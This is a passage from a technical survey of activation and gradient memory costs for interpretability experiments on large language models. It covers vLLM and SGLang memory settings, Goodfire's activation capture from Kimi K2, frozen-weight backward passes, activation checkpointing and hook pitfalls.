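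Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) avoid this in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* by postponing the projection. While the model generates text, their hooks save only the newest token's vector at each layer. After generation, the program projects the saved vectors in batches, one layer and site at a time, and keeps only the top few tokens for each position. For the 405B model, the largest temporary item would then be one layer's logits, about 0.5 GB in bf16 for 2,048 tokens.

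Their memory formula is the same as the capture formula above. For 1,500 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it gives 1.97 GB per site. Saving the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream takes 5.9 GB.

The arithmetic is right, but the paper's measurements warrant more caution. It reports using up to 7 times less activation memory and running up to 41 times faster than an earlier tool, yet none of its tables includes memory use. The caption of its throughput summary still contains the note "Replace dummy values with measured results". The text gives 75 seconds for a 1,500-token run that a table lists at 61.3 seconds. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The speed comparison also can't isolate the effect of postponing the projection, because the earlier tool reruns the model for each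 layer.

Desai and colleagues calculate probabilities over only the top few tokens, so these always add up to 100%. If the top three tokens have true probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%, they appear as 50%, 25% and 25%, making the layer's prediction look more certain than it is. Computing the probabilities over the full vocabulary and then keeping only the top few fixes this without storing any more numbers.

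A researcher who needs only activations can set the return type to `None` in TransformerLens to skip computing the logits.

### Memory that inference engines reserve

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang run large models much faster than ordinary research code, so they are attractive for capturing activations at scale. To serve many users at once, they take nearly all of the GPU's memory at startup and use most of the space not occupied by weights for the KV cache. By default, vLLM takes 92% of each GPU's memory. On an 80 GB H100, that leaves 6.4 GB for anything outside the engine's memory budget, including activations saved by a hook.

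For Llama 405B in FP8 on eight H100s, the weights take 51 GB per GPU. The rest of vLLM's share of GPU memory has room for a cache of more than 300,000 tokens, of which a 2,048-token experiment uses less than 1%. A hook can't use the unused cache, so an 8.5 GB capture on one of the GPUs would run out of memory.

Shrinking the cache before starting solves this. vLLM's `--kv-cache-memory-bytes` option sets the cache size directly and overrides the 92% rule. The researcher usually has to lower the maximum context length too, since vLLM won't start if the cache can't hold one request of that length. SGLang has a setting for the fraction of memory that weights and cache may take together. SGLang's *hyperparameter tuning* recommends leaving 5 to 8 GB for activations as a rule of thumb, and lowering the fraction to 0.8 or 0.7 if memory runs out. In the Llama example, a fraction of 0.7 would leave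 24 GB per GPU unreserved and still allow about 80,000 tokens of cache.

### Goodfire's capture from Kimi K2 Thinking

The interpretability company Goodfire modified SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a 1-trillion-parameter model. Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, many of which match recognizable concepts. Training one for a model this large needed activations from 3 billion tokens, which would take 347 days to collect at 100 tokens per second.

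Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the team avoided slowing the model down. Copying each activation straight to CPU memory would force the GPU to wait, so the copy happens in stages:

1. At the chosen layer, the program copies the residual stream into a staging buffer on the same GPU. The buffer comes from memory set aside in advance, so this step is fast and the forward pass continues immediately.
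2. It places a small record in a queue in CPU memory. The record says where the copy is, which tokens it belongs to, and how to check that the GPU has finished writing it.
3. A separate thread waits for that signal and moves the activation to pinned CPU memory, which the operating system never moves or swaps out. The GPU can transfer data there directly while it continues computing.
4. A writer thread sorts the activations, compresses them and saves them to disk.

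The vectors must be sorted because SGLang joins tokens from unrelated prompts into one long batch and splits long prompts across several passes. The writer uses the queued records to identify each vector's document and position.

Two decisions kept the modification small. The model was split across eight GPUs, so the team captured the residual stream right after the GPUs combined their results, when the complete vector was available. They also ran the model only on existing text, which let them process many tokens in parallel and ignore an SGLang optimization that mainly speeds up generation and is hard to combine with hooks.

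The system processed 14,000 tokens per second on one node of eight GPUs. Ten nodes finished the 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire estimated that a simpler approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. The team then used the autoencoder's directions to steer the model's reasoning during generation.

This design used little GPU memory because the buffer holds only activations that are waiting to be moved off the GPU. Each of Kimi K2's vectors has 7,168 entries and takes 14 KB in bf16, so even a backlog of 8,192 tokens needs only 0.12 GB. The design needed much more storage. The single layer took about 33 TB after compression, compared with the 43 TB the capture formula gives for uncompressed activations. Saving all 61 layers would have produced 2.6 PB before compression, and each node would have had to move 12 GB per second to keep up.

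## What a backward pass stores when the weights are frozen

Computing gradients takes far more memory than capturing activations. For one 2,048-token prompt on Llama 3.1 405B, a backward pass with frozen weights needs about 90 GB of stored activations, while capturing the residual stream after every layer takes 8.5 GB. With trainable weights, the backward pass would need about 134 GB, and the additional memory would all go to storing the inputs to the linear layers.

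### Why a frozen linear layer stores nothing

For a linear layer **y** = *W***x**, the activation gradient *W*ᵀ(∂*s*/∂**y**) uses the weights, which are in memory anyway, but not the input **x**. Only the weight gradient (∂*s*/∂**y**)**x**ᵀ depends on **x**, so if the weights are frozen, the forward pass can discard **x** as soon as it has computed **y**.

*TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) used this fact to train image models on devices with little memory. It froze the weight matrices and trained the biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) and some small extra modules. The gradient for the biases is ∂*s*/∂**y**, so computing it requires no stored input either.

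The saving depends on the software discarding the input. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, stacked identical layers with tiny weights and 512 MiB inputs, made only the fourth layer trainable, and measured peak memory at different depths. PyTorch 2.2.1 stored no inputs for frozen linear layers but stored all of them for frozen convolution layers. Some new language models contain short convolutions over neighbouring tokens. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, listed in Raschka's gallery, applies them to the keys, the attention output and the MoE output. If PyTorch still treats convolutions the same way, these models store the convolutions' inputs even when every weight is frozen.

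### Operations that still need stored values

The other operations in a layer are not linear in their inputs, so their gradients depend on values from the forward pass. Let **g** be the gradient of the score with respect to an operation's output **y**.

- **Activation function.** Llama's feed-forward block uses SiLU, f(x) = xσ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The input gradient is f′(x) times **g**, with f′(x) = σ(x)(1 + x(1 − σ(x))), so the forward pass has to keep x. The older ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, needs only one bit per value to record the sign.
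- **Elementwise product.** In a gated feed-forward block, two matrices expand the same input. One result goes through SiLU and then multiplies the other, entry by entry: **y** = **u** ∘ **v**. The gradient for **u** is **v** ∘ **g** and the gradient for **v** is **u** ∘ **g**, so the backward pass needs both factors.
- **Normalization.** RMSNorm divides a vector of n entries by its root-mean-square size r, so **y** = **x**/r. Since r depends on every entry, the input gradient is (**g** − **y**(**y** · **g**)/n)/r. The forward pass has to keep r and either **x** or **y**.
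- **Attention.** Queries multiply keys, and attention weights multiply values. In both products, the gradient for one factor needs the other. Softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to one, also needs its own output.

Adding a block's output to the residual stream stores nothing, because the gradient passes unchanged to both terms. The rotation that encodes token positions in queries and keys is linear, so it stores no activations either.

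Attention weights would be the largest item if they were stored, since there is one for every pair of tokens in every head. Fused attention software such as FlashAttention avoids storing them. It keeps the queries, keys, values and output, plus one number per head and token, and recomputes the attention weights in small blocks during the backward pass.

### Adapting the training formula

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a widely used formula for training:

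**stored activations per layer in bytes = sbh(34 + 5as/h)**

Here s is the number of tokens per sequence, b the number of sequences, h the width of the residual stream and a the number of attention heads. The formula applies to a model with 16-bit activations, trainable weights, dropout and an ungated feed-forward block four times as wide as the residual stream. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, and the backward pass needs a stored record of which ones.

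The next table breaks the formula into its terms and shows which remain with frozen weights, fused attention and no dropout.

| Stored value | Training formula | Frozen, fused, no dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two normalizations | 4sbh | 4sbh |
| Shared input to the query, key and value matrices | 2sbh | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values | 6sbh | 6sbh |
| Softmax output, its dropout mask and the result | 5as²b | 0 |
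| Attention output | 2sbh | 2sbh |
| Input to the first feed-forward matrix | 2sbh | 0 |
| Input to the activation function | 8sbh | 8sbh |
| Input to the second feed-forward matrix | 8sbh | 0 |
| Two other dropout masks | 2sbh | 0 |
| **Total** | **sbh(34 + 5as/h)** | **20sbh** |

The attention output stays in the last column because fused attention uses it in its backward pass. Training also uses it to compute the next matrix's weight gradient, which isn't needed when the weights are frozen.

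Llama differs from this older design in two ways. Grouped-query attention makes the keys and values much smaller, and the gated feed-forward block stores two expanded vectors, one from each matrix. With k key-value heads of size d and a feed-forward width of f, the formula becomes:

**stored activations per layer in bytes = sb(8h + 4kd + 4f)**

The term 8h covers four vectors of width h at 2 bytes per number: two normalization inputs, the queries and the attention output. The term 4f holds if one fused operation handles the gate and recomputes SiLU's output instead of storing it.

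For Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to 21.25sbh bytes per layer. The unadapted training formula gives 114sbh, because its 5as/h term is 80 at 2,048 tokens. Over 126 layers with a batch size of one, that is 482 GB, more than five times what an attribution run with fused attention stores.

### Llama 3.1 405B line by line

| Stored value | Numbers per token per layer, frozen | Numbers per token per layer, trainable | All layers, 2,048 tokens, frozen |
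|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the first normalization | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8.5 GB |
| Its output, which enters the query, key and value matrices | 0 | 16,384 | 0 |
| Queries | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8.5 GB |
| Keys and values | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1.1 GB |
| Attention output | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8.5 GB |
| Input to the second normalization | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8.5 GB |
| Its output, which enters the feed-forward block | 0 | 16,384 | 0 |
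| Input to SiLU | 53,248 | 53,248 | 27.5 GB |
| The vector that SiLU's output multiplies | 53,248 | 53,248 | 27.5 GB |
| Their product, which enters the down projection | 0 | 53,248 | 0 |
| **Total** | **174,080** | **260,096** | **89.8 GB** |

At 2 bytes per number, the frozen model stores 43.9 MB of activations per token across all layers. The trainable model would store 65.5 MB per token, or 134.2 GB for the whole prompt. Freezing the weights reduces activation memory by about a third. The feed-forward blocks account for 61% of the frozen model's total.

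Eight H200s have 316 GB left after loading the weights in bf16. That would hold the activations for about 7,200 tokens if they were split evenly across the GPUs and nothing else needed memory. Longer prompts require activation checkpointing, which recomputes some activations instead of storing them.

### What unfused code adds

The 90 GB figure assumes that each normalization, gate and attention block runs as one fused operation. Ordinary PyTorch code often splits each one into several steps, and each step may keep its own copy.

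| What the code does | Extra memory for Llama at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|
| Keeps SiLU's output as a separate tensor | 27.5 GB |
| Converts normalization inputs to fp32 | 16.9 GB |
| Copies the keys and values for every query head | 15.9 GB |
| Stores the attention weights in bf16 | 135 GB |
| Stores the attention weights in both fp32 and bf16 | 406 GB |

The first two are common. In *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) count both for the first LLaMA models and warn that RMSNorm often consists of several smaller operations that may add more. Together they raise the total for Llama 3.1 405B to 134 GB. Fused code with trainable weights happens to have the same total, so measuring 134 GB doesn't prove that a researcher forgot to freeze the model.

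The last row applies when code computes the softmax in fp32 and converts the result back to bf16, as the unfused attention in Hugging Face's Transformers does. A researcher who switches to that implementation to capture attention weights should switch back before computing gradients, unless the experiment needs both in the same run.

### How much freezing saves in other models

Published estimates of the memory saved by freezing the weights range from about a fifth to almost half. *Block Selective Reprogramming for On-device Training of Vision Transformers* (Sarkar, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one block of DeiT-S, a small image model, stores 5.5 MB when trainable and 2.9 MB when frozen. The smaller figure appears to be calculated rather than measured, since it equals the sum of three tensor sizes listed in the paper: 0.87 MB for queries, keys and values, 0.89 MB for the softmax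 input and 1.15 MB for the input to the activation function.

That sum leaves out the inputs to the two normalizations, which Sarkar and colleagues class as linear layers. Batch normalization with fixed statistics is linear, but DeiT-S uses layer normalization, which is nonlinear because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. The missing inputs take another 0.58 MB, and the 5.5 MB total adds up only if it includes them. The frozen block therefore needs about 3.5 MB, so freezing saves 37% instead of 47%.

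Yang and colleagues list every tensor in a LLaMA-13B block, measured in units of one 16-bit vector of the residual stream's width per token. The block stores 21.8 units when trainable and 16.1 when frozen, a saving of 26%. The percentage saved is smaller with unfused attention, because the attention weights stay in memory whether or not the block is frozen. According to *MISA* (2025), a paper on training selected parts of a model, a layer with ReLU and unfused attention stores 15sbh + as²b numbers when trainable and 8sbh + as²b when frozen, where s is the sequence length, b the batch size, h the width and a the number of attention heads. With Llama 405B's width and head count at 2,048 tokens, freezing saves 23%.

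Direct measurements show that most of the memory remains after freezing, though none isolates attribution. Bhatia and Dangel ran Llama 3 8B on 8 sequences of 256 tokens. Peak memory in the forward pass was 9% lower when only the normalization weights were trainable than when all weights were. That peak includes about 16 GB of model weights, which freezing doesn't shrink, so the stored activations fell by more than 9%.

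Other evidence comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its linear layers. LoRA stores somewhat more than attribution does, because computing gradients for the added matrices requires their inputs. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B with LoRA took less than 1 GB for gradients and optimizer states but up to 64 GB for activations. The memory figures for some of the largest configurations in that comparison are estimates.

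Yang and colleagues also changed the nonlinear operations to save memory. Their version of SiLU gives the same output but approximates the derivative with four fixed values, so it stores 2 bits per number instead of 16. Their version of RMSNorm shares one stored vector with the linear layer that follows. Together, the two changes cut peak memory for fine-tuning LLaMA-13B from 31.4 to 22.3 GiB, or 29%. The changes saved only 8% and 12% separately, and Yang and colleagues suspect that details of the fine-tuning software explain why the combined saving is larger than the sum.

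Neither change is well suited to attribution. The approximate derivative would alter the gradients the researcher wants to study, and Yang and colleagues tested it only for fine-tuning. The shared vector saves no memory when the next layer is frozen, because that layer doesn't store its input.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

For each token, an MoE layer stores the expanded vectors of only the experts that process it. In DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through 8 routed experts and one shared expert, all with a width of 2,048. At two vectors per expert, each MoE layer stores 9 × 2 × 2,048 = 36,864 numbers per token. The first three layers are dense, with a feed-forward width of 18,432, and store the same amount.

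The router adds a second cost. It computes a mixing weight pₑ for each chosen expert, and the layer adds up the expert outputs **E**ₑ multiplied by these weights:

**y** = Σₑ pₑ**E**ₑ, so ∂*s*/∂pₑ = **E**ₑ · ∂*s*/∂**y**

The backward pass needs each routed expert's output to compute the gradient for that expert's mixing weight. For DeepSeek-V3, these outputs total 8 × 7,168 = 57,344 numbers per token per layer, more than the experts' expanded vectors combined.

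Software can avoid storing each expert's output by applying the mixing weight pₑ before the expert's down projection. That projection is linear, so the result is the same apart from rounding. The gradient for pₑ then needs only the 2,048-entry vector that enters the down projection, which the backward pass can recompute from the two expanded vectors it already has.

A researcher can also detach the mixing weights, so that the backward pass treats them as constants. This saves the same memory but changes the result, because the gradient omits the activation's influence on the mixing weights. Even the full gradient doesn't account for the router selecting different experts, which a patch may cause, because that change is discontinuous and has no useful derivative.

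In Kimi K3, 16 routed and 2 shared experts process each token, and their expanded vectors take 41.7 GB at 2,048 tokens. The routed experts' outputs are half as wide as the residual stream and would add 21.6 GB.

### Latent attention and linear attention

DeepSeek-V3's attention layers normally store much more for a backward pass than for the KV cache. The cache holds 576 numbers per token per layer. To compute attention over a whole prompt, the software normally expands these into separate keys and values for all 128 heads, and the backward pass needs the expanded versions.

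Queries and keys each have 192 entries per head, 128 for content and 64 for position. Values and outputs each have 128. With 128 heads, that makes 128 × (192 + 192 + 128 + 128) = 81,920 numbers per token per layer. Llama's attention layers store 34,816 each per token, although its residual stream is more than twice as wide.

Inference software often skips the expansion by merging the expansion matrices into the query and output calculations. This increases what a backward pass has to store, because each head then has a 576-entry query and a 512-entry output, which brings the total to about 140,000 numbers.

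DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its queries, to 1,536 entries, and normalizes both compressed vectors. The full count for a frozen model with fused operations is:

| Stored value in DeepSeek-V3 | Numbers per token per layer | All layers, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the two main normalizations | 14,336 | 3.6 GB |
| Compressed queries, keys and values before normalization | 2,048 | 0.5 GB |
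| Expanded queries, keys and values, and attention output | 81,920 | 20.5 GB |
| Expanded vectors in the feed-forward blocks | 36,864 | 9.2 GB |
| Outputs of the routed experts (58 layers) | 57,344 | 13.6 GB |
| **Total** | **192,512** | **47.4 GB** |

This is about half of Llama's total and roughly 330 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's KV cache for the same prompt. Applying the mixing weights before the down projection would reduce it to 33.8 GB.

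The linear-attention layers in Kimi K3 have a similar problem. Each head reads its state matrix **S** by computing **S**ᵀ**q**, so the gradient for the query **q** needs **S** as it was at that token. Storing every version of the matrix in fp32 would take 889 GB for 2,048 tokens. Linear-attention software avoids this by processing tokens in chunks and rebuilding the states inside each chunk.

### Models that run layers more than once

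The number of stored activations depends on how many times the model applies its layers, because each pass through the same weights has different inputs. Raschka's gallery includes several looped models, which run some layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times, so its 24 distinct layers produce 48 applications and twice the stored activations that its layer count suggests. A 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model has 56 applications from 36 layers.

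GLM-5.4 runs 106 layer applications from 78 layers, so where the activation sits matters more than usual when computing its gradient. The gradient involves 24 layer applications for an activation just after the loop, compared with 80 for one just before it.

### Setting up the backward pass

Freezing the weights with `model.requires_grad_(False)` before the forward pass avoids 812 GB of weight gradients and 44 GB of stored linear-layer inputs for Llama 405B in bf16. If the weights are not frozen, calling `torch.autograd.grad` for a chosen activation avoids only the weight gradients, because PyTorch stores the inputs during the forward pass, before the researcher requests specific gradients.

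PyTorch stores values only for operations that depend on the activation the researcher marks as needing a gradient, so the graph starts at that activation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for fine-tuning, where only operations between the earliest trainable part and the loss need stored values.

A hook can start the backward graph at a chosen layer by calling `requires_grad_()` on the residual stream at that layer's input. Each of Llama's layers from that point on stores 0.71 GB for 2,048 tokens, and the layers below store nothing. Gradients for the last 26 layers therefore need 18.5 GB, compared with 90 GB for all layers. If an experiment needs gradients at layers 40 and 80, marking the input to layer 40 is enough, because the backward pass goes through layer 80 to reach layer 40.

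Sarkar and colleagues found the same effect in training. When they trained only the last two of DeiT-S's 12 blocks, training memory fell by a factor of 5.8, and each additional block they trained added almost the same amount of memory.

Hugging Face's fine-tuning library can undo this saving. Li and colleagues point out that it calls `enable_input_require_grads()` when it uses one form of gradient checkpointing. That function marks the token vectors at the bottom of the model as requiring gradients, so the computation graph covers every layer again.

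The last step is to compute the score only where the experiment needs it. For all 2,048 positions, Llama's logits take 1.05 GB in fp32, and the backward pass creates a gradient of the same size that is almost entirely zeros. For a batch of 64 prompts, the logits and their gradient would take 67 GB each. Selecting the final token's vector before multiplying by the output matrix reduces each to about 0.5 MB per prompt. In the Transformers library, setting `logits_to_keep=1` does this.

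A few experiments don't need stored activations. To estimate the effect of one patch, the researcher needs only the product **g** · (**h**′ − **h**), not the whole gradient. Forward-mode differentiation can compute this product in a single pass. It carries the effect of a small change up through the layers along with the ordinary values, so it can discard each layer's values as it goes. Li and colleagues estimate that each of these passes takes 1.5 to 3 times as much compute as a forward pass. That is worthwhile for one patch, but testing every layer and token of a 2,048-token prompt on Llama would take 258,000 passes.

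## Recomputing or moving stored activations to fit the backward pass

A backward pass through all of Llama 3.1 405B needs 90 GB of stored activations for one 2,048-token prompt. Activation checkpointing cuts this to about 9 GB by discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when the backward pass reaches them. Recomputation makes the run slower, and hooks inside the recomputed layers can produce wrong gradients without raising an error. Moving the activations to CPU memory avoids this hook problem but needs a fast enough link between GPU and CPU.

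### How checkpointing works

The idea comes from older work on automatic differentiation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, turned it into a general method for neural networks. With one checkpoint per layer, it works like this:

1. During the forward pass, the software keeps the input to each layer and discards everything else the layer computes.
2. It computes the score and the gradient of the score with respect to the last layer's output.
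3. It reruns the last layer from its saved input, this time keeping the values that the layer's backward pass needs.
4. It runs the backward pass through that layer, which gives the gradient for the layer's input, and frees the rerun's values.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for each earlier layer in turn.

At 2,048 tokens, the inputs to Llama's 126 layers take 8.5 GB and the layer being rerun takes 0.7 GB. DeepSeek-V3 needs 1.8 GB for its layer inputs and 0.8 GB for the rerun, instead of 47 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four residual streams, and each checkpoint has to include all four, so its layer inputs take 7.2 GB. Some ways of splitting a model also put a full copy of every checkpoint on each GPU.

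The layer inputs are the same values that a residual stream capture saves. A hook that keeps a reference to them adds no memory until the backward pass starts freeing them, while a hook that clones them adds another 8.5 GB.

### How far apart to put the checkpoints

The software can also save an input only every k layers and rerun k layers at a time. Let L be the number of layers, c the size of one layer input and a the size of one layer's stored activations. The peak is then roughly:

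**memory = (L ÷ k) × c + k × a**

The first term shrinks as k grows and the second increases. Setting the derivative, −Lc/k² + a, to zero gives the best spacing:

**k = √(Lc ÷ a)**

If a layer stores only one value as large as its input, then c = a and k = √L. Chen and colleagues derived this rule, which makes memory grow with the square root of the depth. They reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

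A Llama layer's stored activations take more than ten times as much memory as its input, so the best spacing between checkpoints is √(126 × 67 MB ÷ 713 MB) = 3.4 layers. The simple rule, √126, would give a spacing of 11 layers, which saves very little memory compared with a checkpoint at every layer.

| Layers per checkpoint | Saved inputs | Layers being rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 GB | 0.7 GB | 9.2 GB |
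| 2 | 4.2 GB | 1.4 GB | 5.7 GB |
| 3 | 2.8 GB | 2.1 GB | 5.0 GB |
| 6 | 1.4 GB | 4.3 GB | 5.7 GB |
| 11 | 0.8 GB | 7.8 GB | 8.6 GB |

For a 2,048-token prompt, the first and third rows differ by 4 GB, which seldom matters. At 65,536 tokens, the choice is between using 293 GB and 159 GB of the 316 GB left on a node of eight H200s after loading Llama in bf16.

Chen and colleagues also describe a recursive version, which places checkpoints inside each segment while rerunning it. Memory then grows only with the logarithm of the depth, but the software has to run many layers several times.

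### Recomputing part of a layer

Some stored values take much less computation to recompute than others, so in 2022 Korthikanti and colleagues recomputed only the attention weights and the values derived from them, rather than whole layers. For GPT-3, this saved 70% of activation memory and added 2.7% to the number of operations. On one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the selective method took 7% longer than with no recomputation, while recomputing the whole layer took 39% longer.

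Fused attention now does the same thing by default, so the 90 GB for Llama already reflects the saving. Most of the remaining activations are outputs of matrix multiplications with 16,384 inputs, and recomputing each value takes 32,768 operations anywhere in the layer. For example, recomputing only the feed-forward block's two expanded vectors frees about 55 GB and repeats 55% of the forward pass. The layer input takes the most operations to recompute because it depends on a down projection with 53,248 inputs, and checkpointing stores only this value.

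Selective recomputation saves more memory when the code isn't fused. Unfused code also stores SiLU's output and fp32 copies of the normalization inputs, which add 44 GB to Llama's total and take almost no time to recompute.

Selective recomputation also suits DeepSeek-V3's latent attention. The expanded queries, keys and values take 16.4 GB, and recomputing them from the compressed vectors takes about 9% of the operations in a forward pass. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a guide to its training software, lists this expansion among the parts that users can choose to recompute. The guide recommends trying selective recomputation first and recomputing whole layers only if the model still doesn't fit in memory.

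### The time it costs with frozen weights

The usual estimate that checkpointing adds a third to the running time comes from training. Leaving aside a small term for attention, Korthikanti and colleagues count 72sbh² operations per layer without recomputation and 96sbh² with it. The forward pass takes 24sbh² operations, and the backward pass takes 48sbh² because it computes two products for each weight matrix during training. With frozen weights, the backward pass computes only one of them and takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

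| | Forward | Backward | Rerun | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Frozen weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Frozen weights, rerun stops early | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 36% |

The last row applies to a checkpoint at every layer. PyTorch's current implementation stops a rerun once it has recomputed every value the backward pass needs. In a frozen Llama layer, nothing after the gated product has to be stored, so the rerun can skip the down projection, which holds 27% of the layer's weights. With a checkpoint every three layers, it can skip only one down projection in three, and the added time rises to about 45%.

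These are ratios of operations, and measured times will differ. The 39% that Korthikanti and colleagues measured exceeds a third because their software ran some communication between GPUs at the same time as the weight-gradient calculation. An attribution run doesn't calculate weight gradients, so it can't overlap communication with them.

Recomputation adds more time when a researcher differentiates several scores after one forward pass. According to the comments in PyTorch's *checkpoint.py*, it clears recomputed values as soon as the backward pass has used them, even if the researcher asks to keep the graph. The backward pass for each score therefore reruns every layer. For ten scores, the total rises from the equivalent of 11 forward passes to as many as 21.

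A researcher with spare memory can checkpoint some layers and store all the activations of the others. With 40 GB, they can store the activations of 47 of Llama's layers and rerun only the other 79, which lowers the added time from 50% to about 31%.

### Approximate recomputation

Ahmed and Oyallon (2026), in *Know What You Need*, reduce the compute needed for the rerun by skipping parts of it. Their method, KEAP, records how much each neuron or attention head contributes to its block's output during the exact forward pass, then recomputes only the largest contributors in the rerun. Each rerun starts from an exact checkpoint, so errors in the recomputed activations don't build up from block to block.

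This worked well for training. Recomputing only two thirds of the parts for each token raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a 488-million-parameter model by at most 2.5%. When the rerun kept only a third of the parts in a 12-layer model, the cosine similarity between approximate and exact activation gradients stayed above 0.85 but fell as the error passed through more layers.

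Attribution tolerates less gradient error, because the individual gradients are the result. At a cosine similarity of 0.85, the two gradients are 32 degrees apart, and the approximate gradient has a component perpendicular to the exact one that is about half its own length. The product **g** · (**h**′ − **h**) can be badly wrong if the two prompts' activations differ mainly in that direction. A neuron that the rerun leaves out also gets no gradient, even if it is nearly inactive on one prompt and strongly active on the other, although patching should find such neurons. Ahmed and Oyallon also offer a randomized version whose errors average out over many runs, but those runs would take more compute than recomputing everything once.

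### Hooks inside a recomputed layer

Exact recomputation gives the right gradient only if the rerun repeats the original computation, and hooks make differences between the two likely. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025), such a difference can raise an error or lead to "silently incorrect gradients".

PyTorch has two implementations of activation checkpointing, and the one selected by `use_reentrant=False` is the better choice for interpretability work. The older one doesn't record a graph during the forward pass, doesn't support `torch.autograd.grad`, and gives no gradients unless an input to the checkpointed part requires them.

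The mildest problem is that a hook inside a checkpointed layer runs once in the forward pass and usually again in the rerun. A hook that appends to a list then saves most activations twice, with the second set in reverse layer order. A hook that saves by name overwrites the original tensor with the recomputed one. If the hook doesn't detach the recomputed tensor, the rerun's graph stays in memory, which can bring back most of the 90 GB across all layers. Counting calls doesn't reliably distinguish the passes, because a rerun that stops early may never reach a hook near the end of the layer.

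Hooks that edit activations cause more serious errors. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector to the attention output in layer 40, removes the hook after the forward pass, and then calls `backward()`. The score was computed with the steering vector, but layer 40 is rerun without it, so the backward pass uses the derivatives of an unsteered layer. Gradients in later layers are still correct because the later checkpoints contain the steered values, but gradients in layer 40 and earlier layers may be wrong. PyTorch's default check doesn't catch this error because it compares only the shape, data type and device of the recomputed tensors, and adding a vector changes none of these.

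Retained gradients can also be lost. With `use_reentrant=False`, gradients flow through the graph from the first forward pass, and the rerun only supplies the missing values. If a hook calls `retain_grad()` on its output and the rerun replaces the saved tensor, the replacement's gradient is empty.

Randomness is a problem mainly when a hook generates it. PyTorch restores its own random state before recomputing activations, so ordinary dropout repeats correctly, but a hook that draws noise from NumPy gets different noise the second time. Drawing the noise before the forward pass and reusing it avoids this.

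The following pattern handles these cases for a hooked module whose output is a single tensor:

```python
acts, grads = {}, {}
rerun = False

def hook(module, inputs, output):
    output = output + alpha * v      # same edit in both passes
    if not rerun:                    # record in the first pass only
        acts[module] = output.detach().clone()
        output.register_hook(
            lambda g: grads.update({module: g.clone()}))
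    return output

handle = module.register_forward_hook(hook)
score = run(model, prompt)           # use_reentrant=False
rerun = True
score.backward()                     # hook still attached
handle.remove()                      # only now
```

The `rerun` flag controls what the hook records and must never control the edit. The inner hook copies the gradient when the backward pass reaches that point, so the copy doesn't depend on which tensor the researcher kept. If the experiment only edits the residual stream between layers, making the edit outside the checkpointed function is simpler, because the next checkpoint then contains the edited value and no rerun has to repeat the edit.

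Mixture-of-experts models need another precaution because the router may pick a different expert during recomputation. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, so recomputed values can differ slightly from the originals. That may be enough to change the router's choice when two experts have nearly equal scores. If the software packs the tokens for all experts into one tensor, the shapes stay the same and PyTorch's check doesn't detect the change.

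Saving the router's choices prevents this, and for DeepSeek-V3 they take up less than 10 MB at 2,048 tokens. If the model uses PyTorch's ordinary top-k operation, the researcher can pass `torch.ops.aten.topk.default` to `create_selective_checkpoint_contexts`, and the rerun will reuse the saved result. In PyTorch 2.6, a region checkpointed this way allows only one backward pass, so computing separate gradients for several scores requires a forward pass for each.

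### A test on a short prompt

Comparing gradients with and without checkpointing reveals most of these errors. For 64 tokens, Llama's full set of stored activations takes only 2.8 GB, so the reference run is cheap:

1. Run the experiment twice without checkpointing, with all hooks and edits in place. The difference between the two gradients is the normal rounding noise.
2. Run it again with checkpointing.
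3. Compare the gradients at the input of the edited layer and at several layers below it. A difference well above the noise means that the rerun didn't match.

Comparing only the layers above the edit would miss a lost edit. A large steering strength makes the error easier to see. Comparing peak memory between the two kinds of run shows whether checkpointing was active. For an MoE model, the researcher should also compare the router's choices in the two passes on a full-length prompt, since near-ties are rare and 64 tokens may contain none.

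### Moving activations to CPU memory

Offloading copies stored activations to CPU memory during the forward pass and back to the GPU for the backward pass. No layer runs twice, so hooks and edits behave as they would without offloading.

NVIDIA's *CPU Offloading* gives the total bandwidth of a standard PCIe Gen5 connection as 128 GB/s, or 64 GB/s in each direction. On eight H200s, each GPU would move 11.2 GB of Llama's activations, which takes 0.18 seconds at that one-way speed. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, the forward pass takes 0.52 seconds, so the copies can finish while the GPU is computing.

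Let T be the transfer time in one direction and F the time for a forward pass. With frozen weights, recomputing everything takes 3F in total. Offloading takes 2 × the larger of T and F if transfers overlap perfectly with computation, and 2F + 2T if they don't overlap at all. Offloading is therefore faster when:

- T is less than 1.5F, with perfect overlap
- T is less than 0.5F, with no overlap.

Both times grow in proportion to the number of tokens as long as attention is a small part of the computation, so we can calculate their ratio for one token on one GPU.

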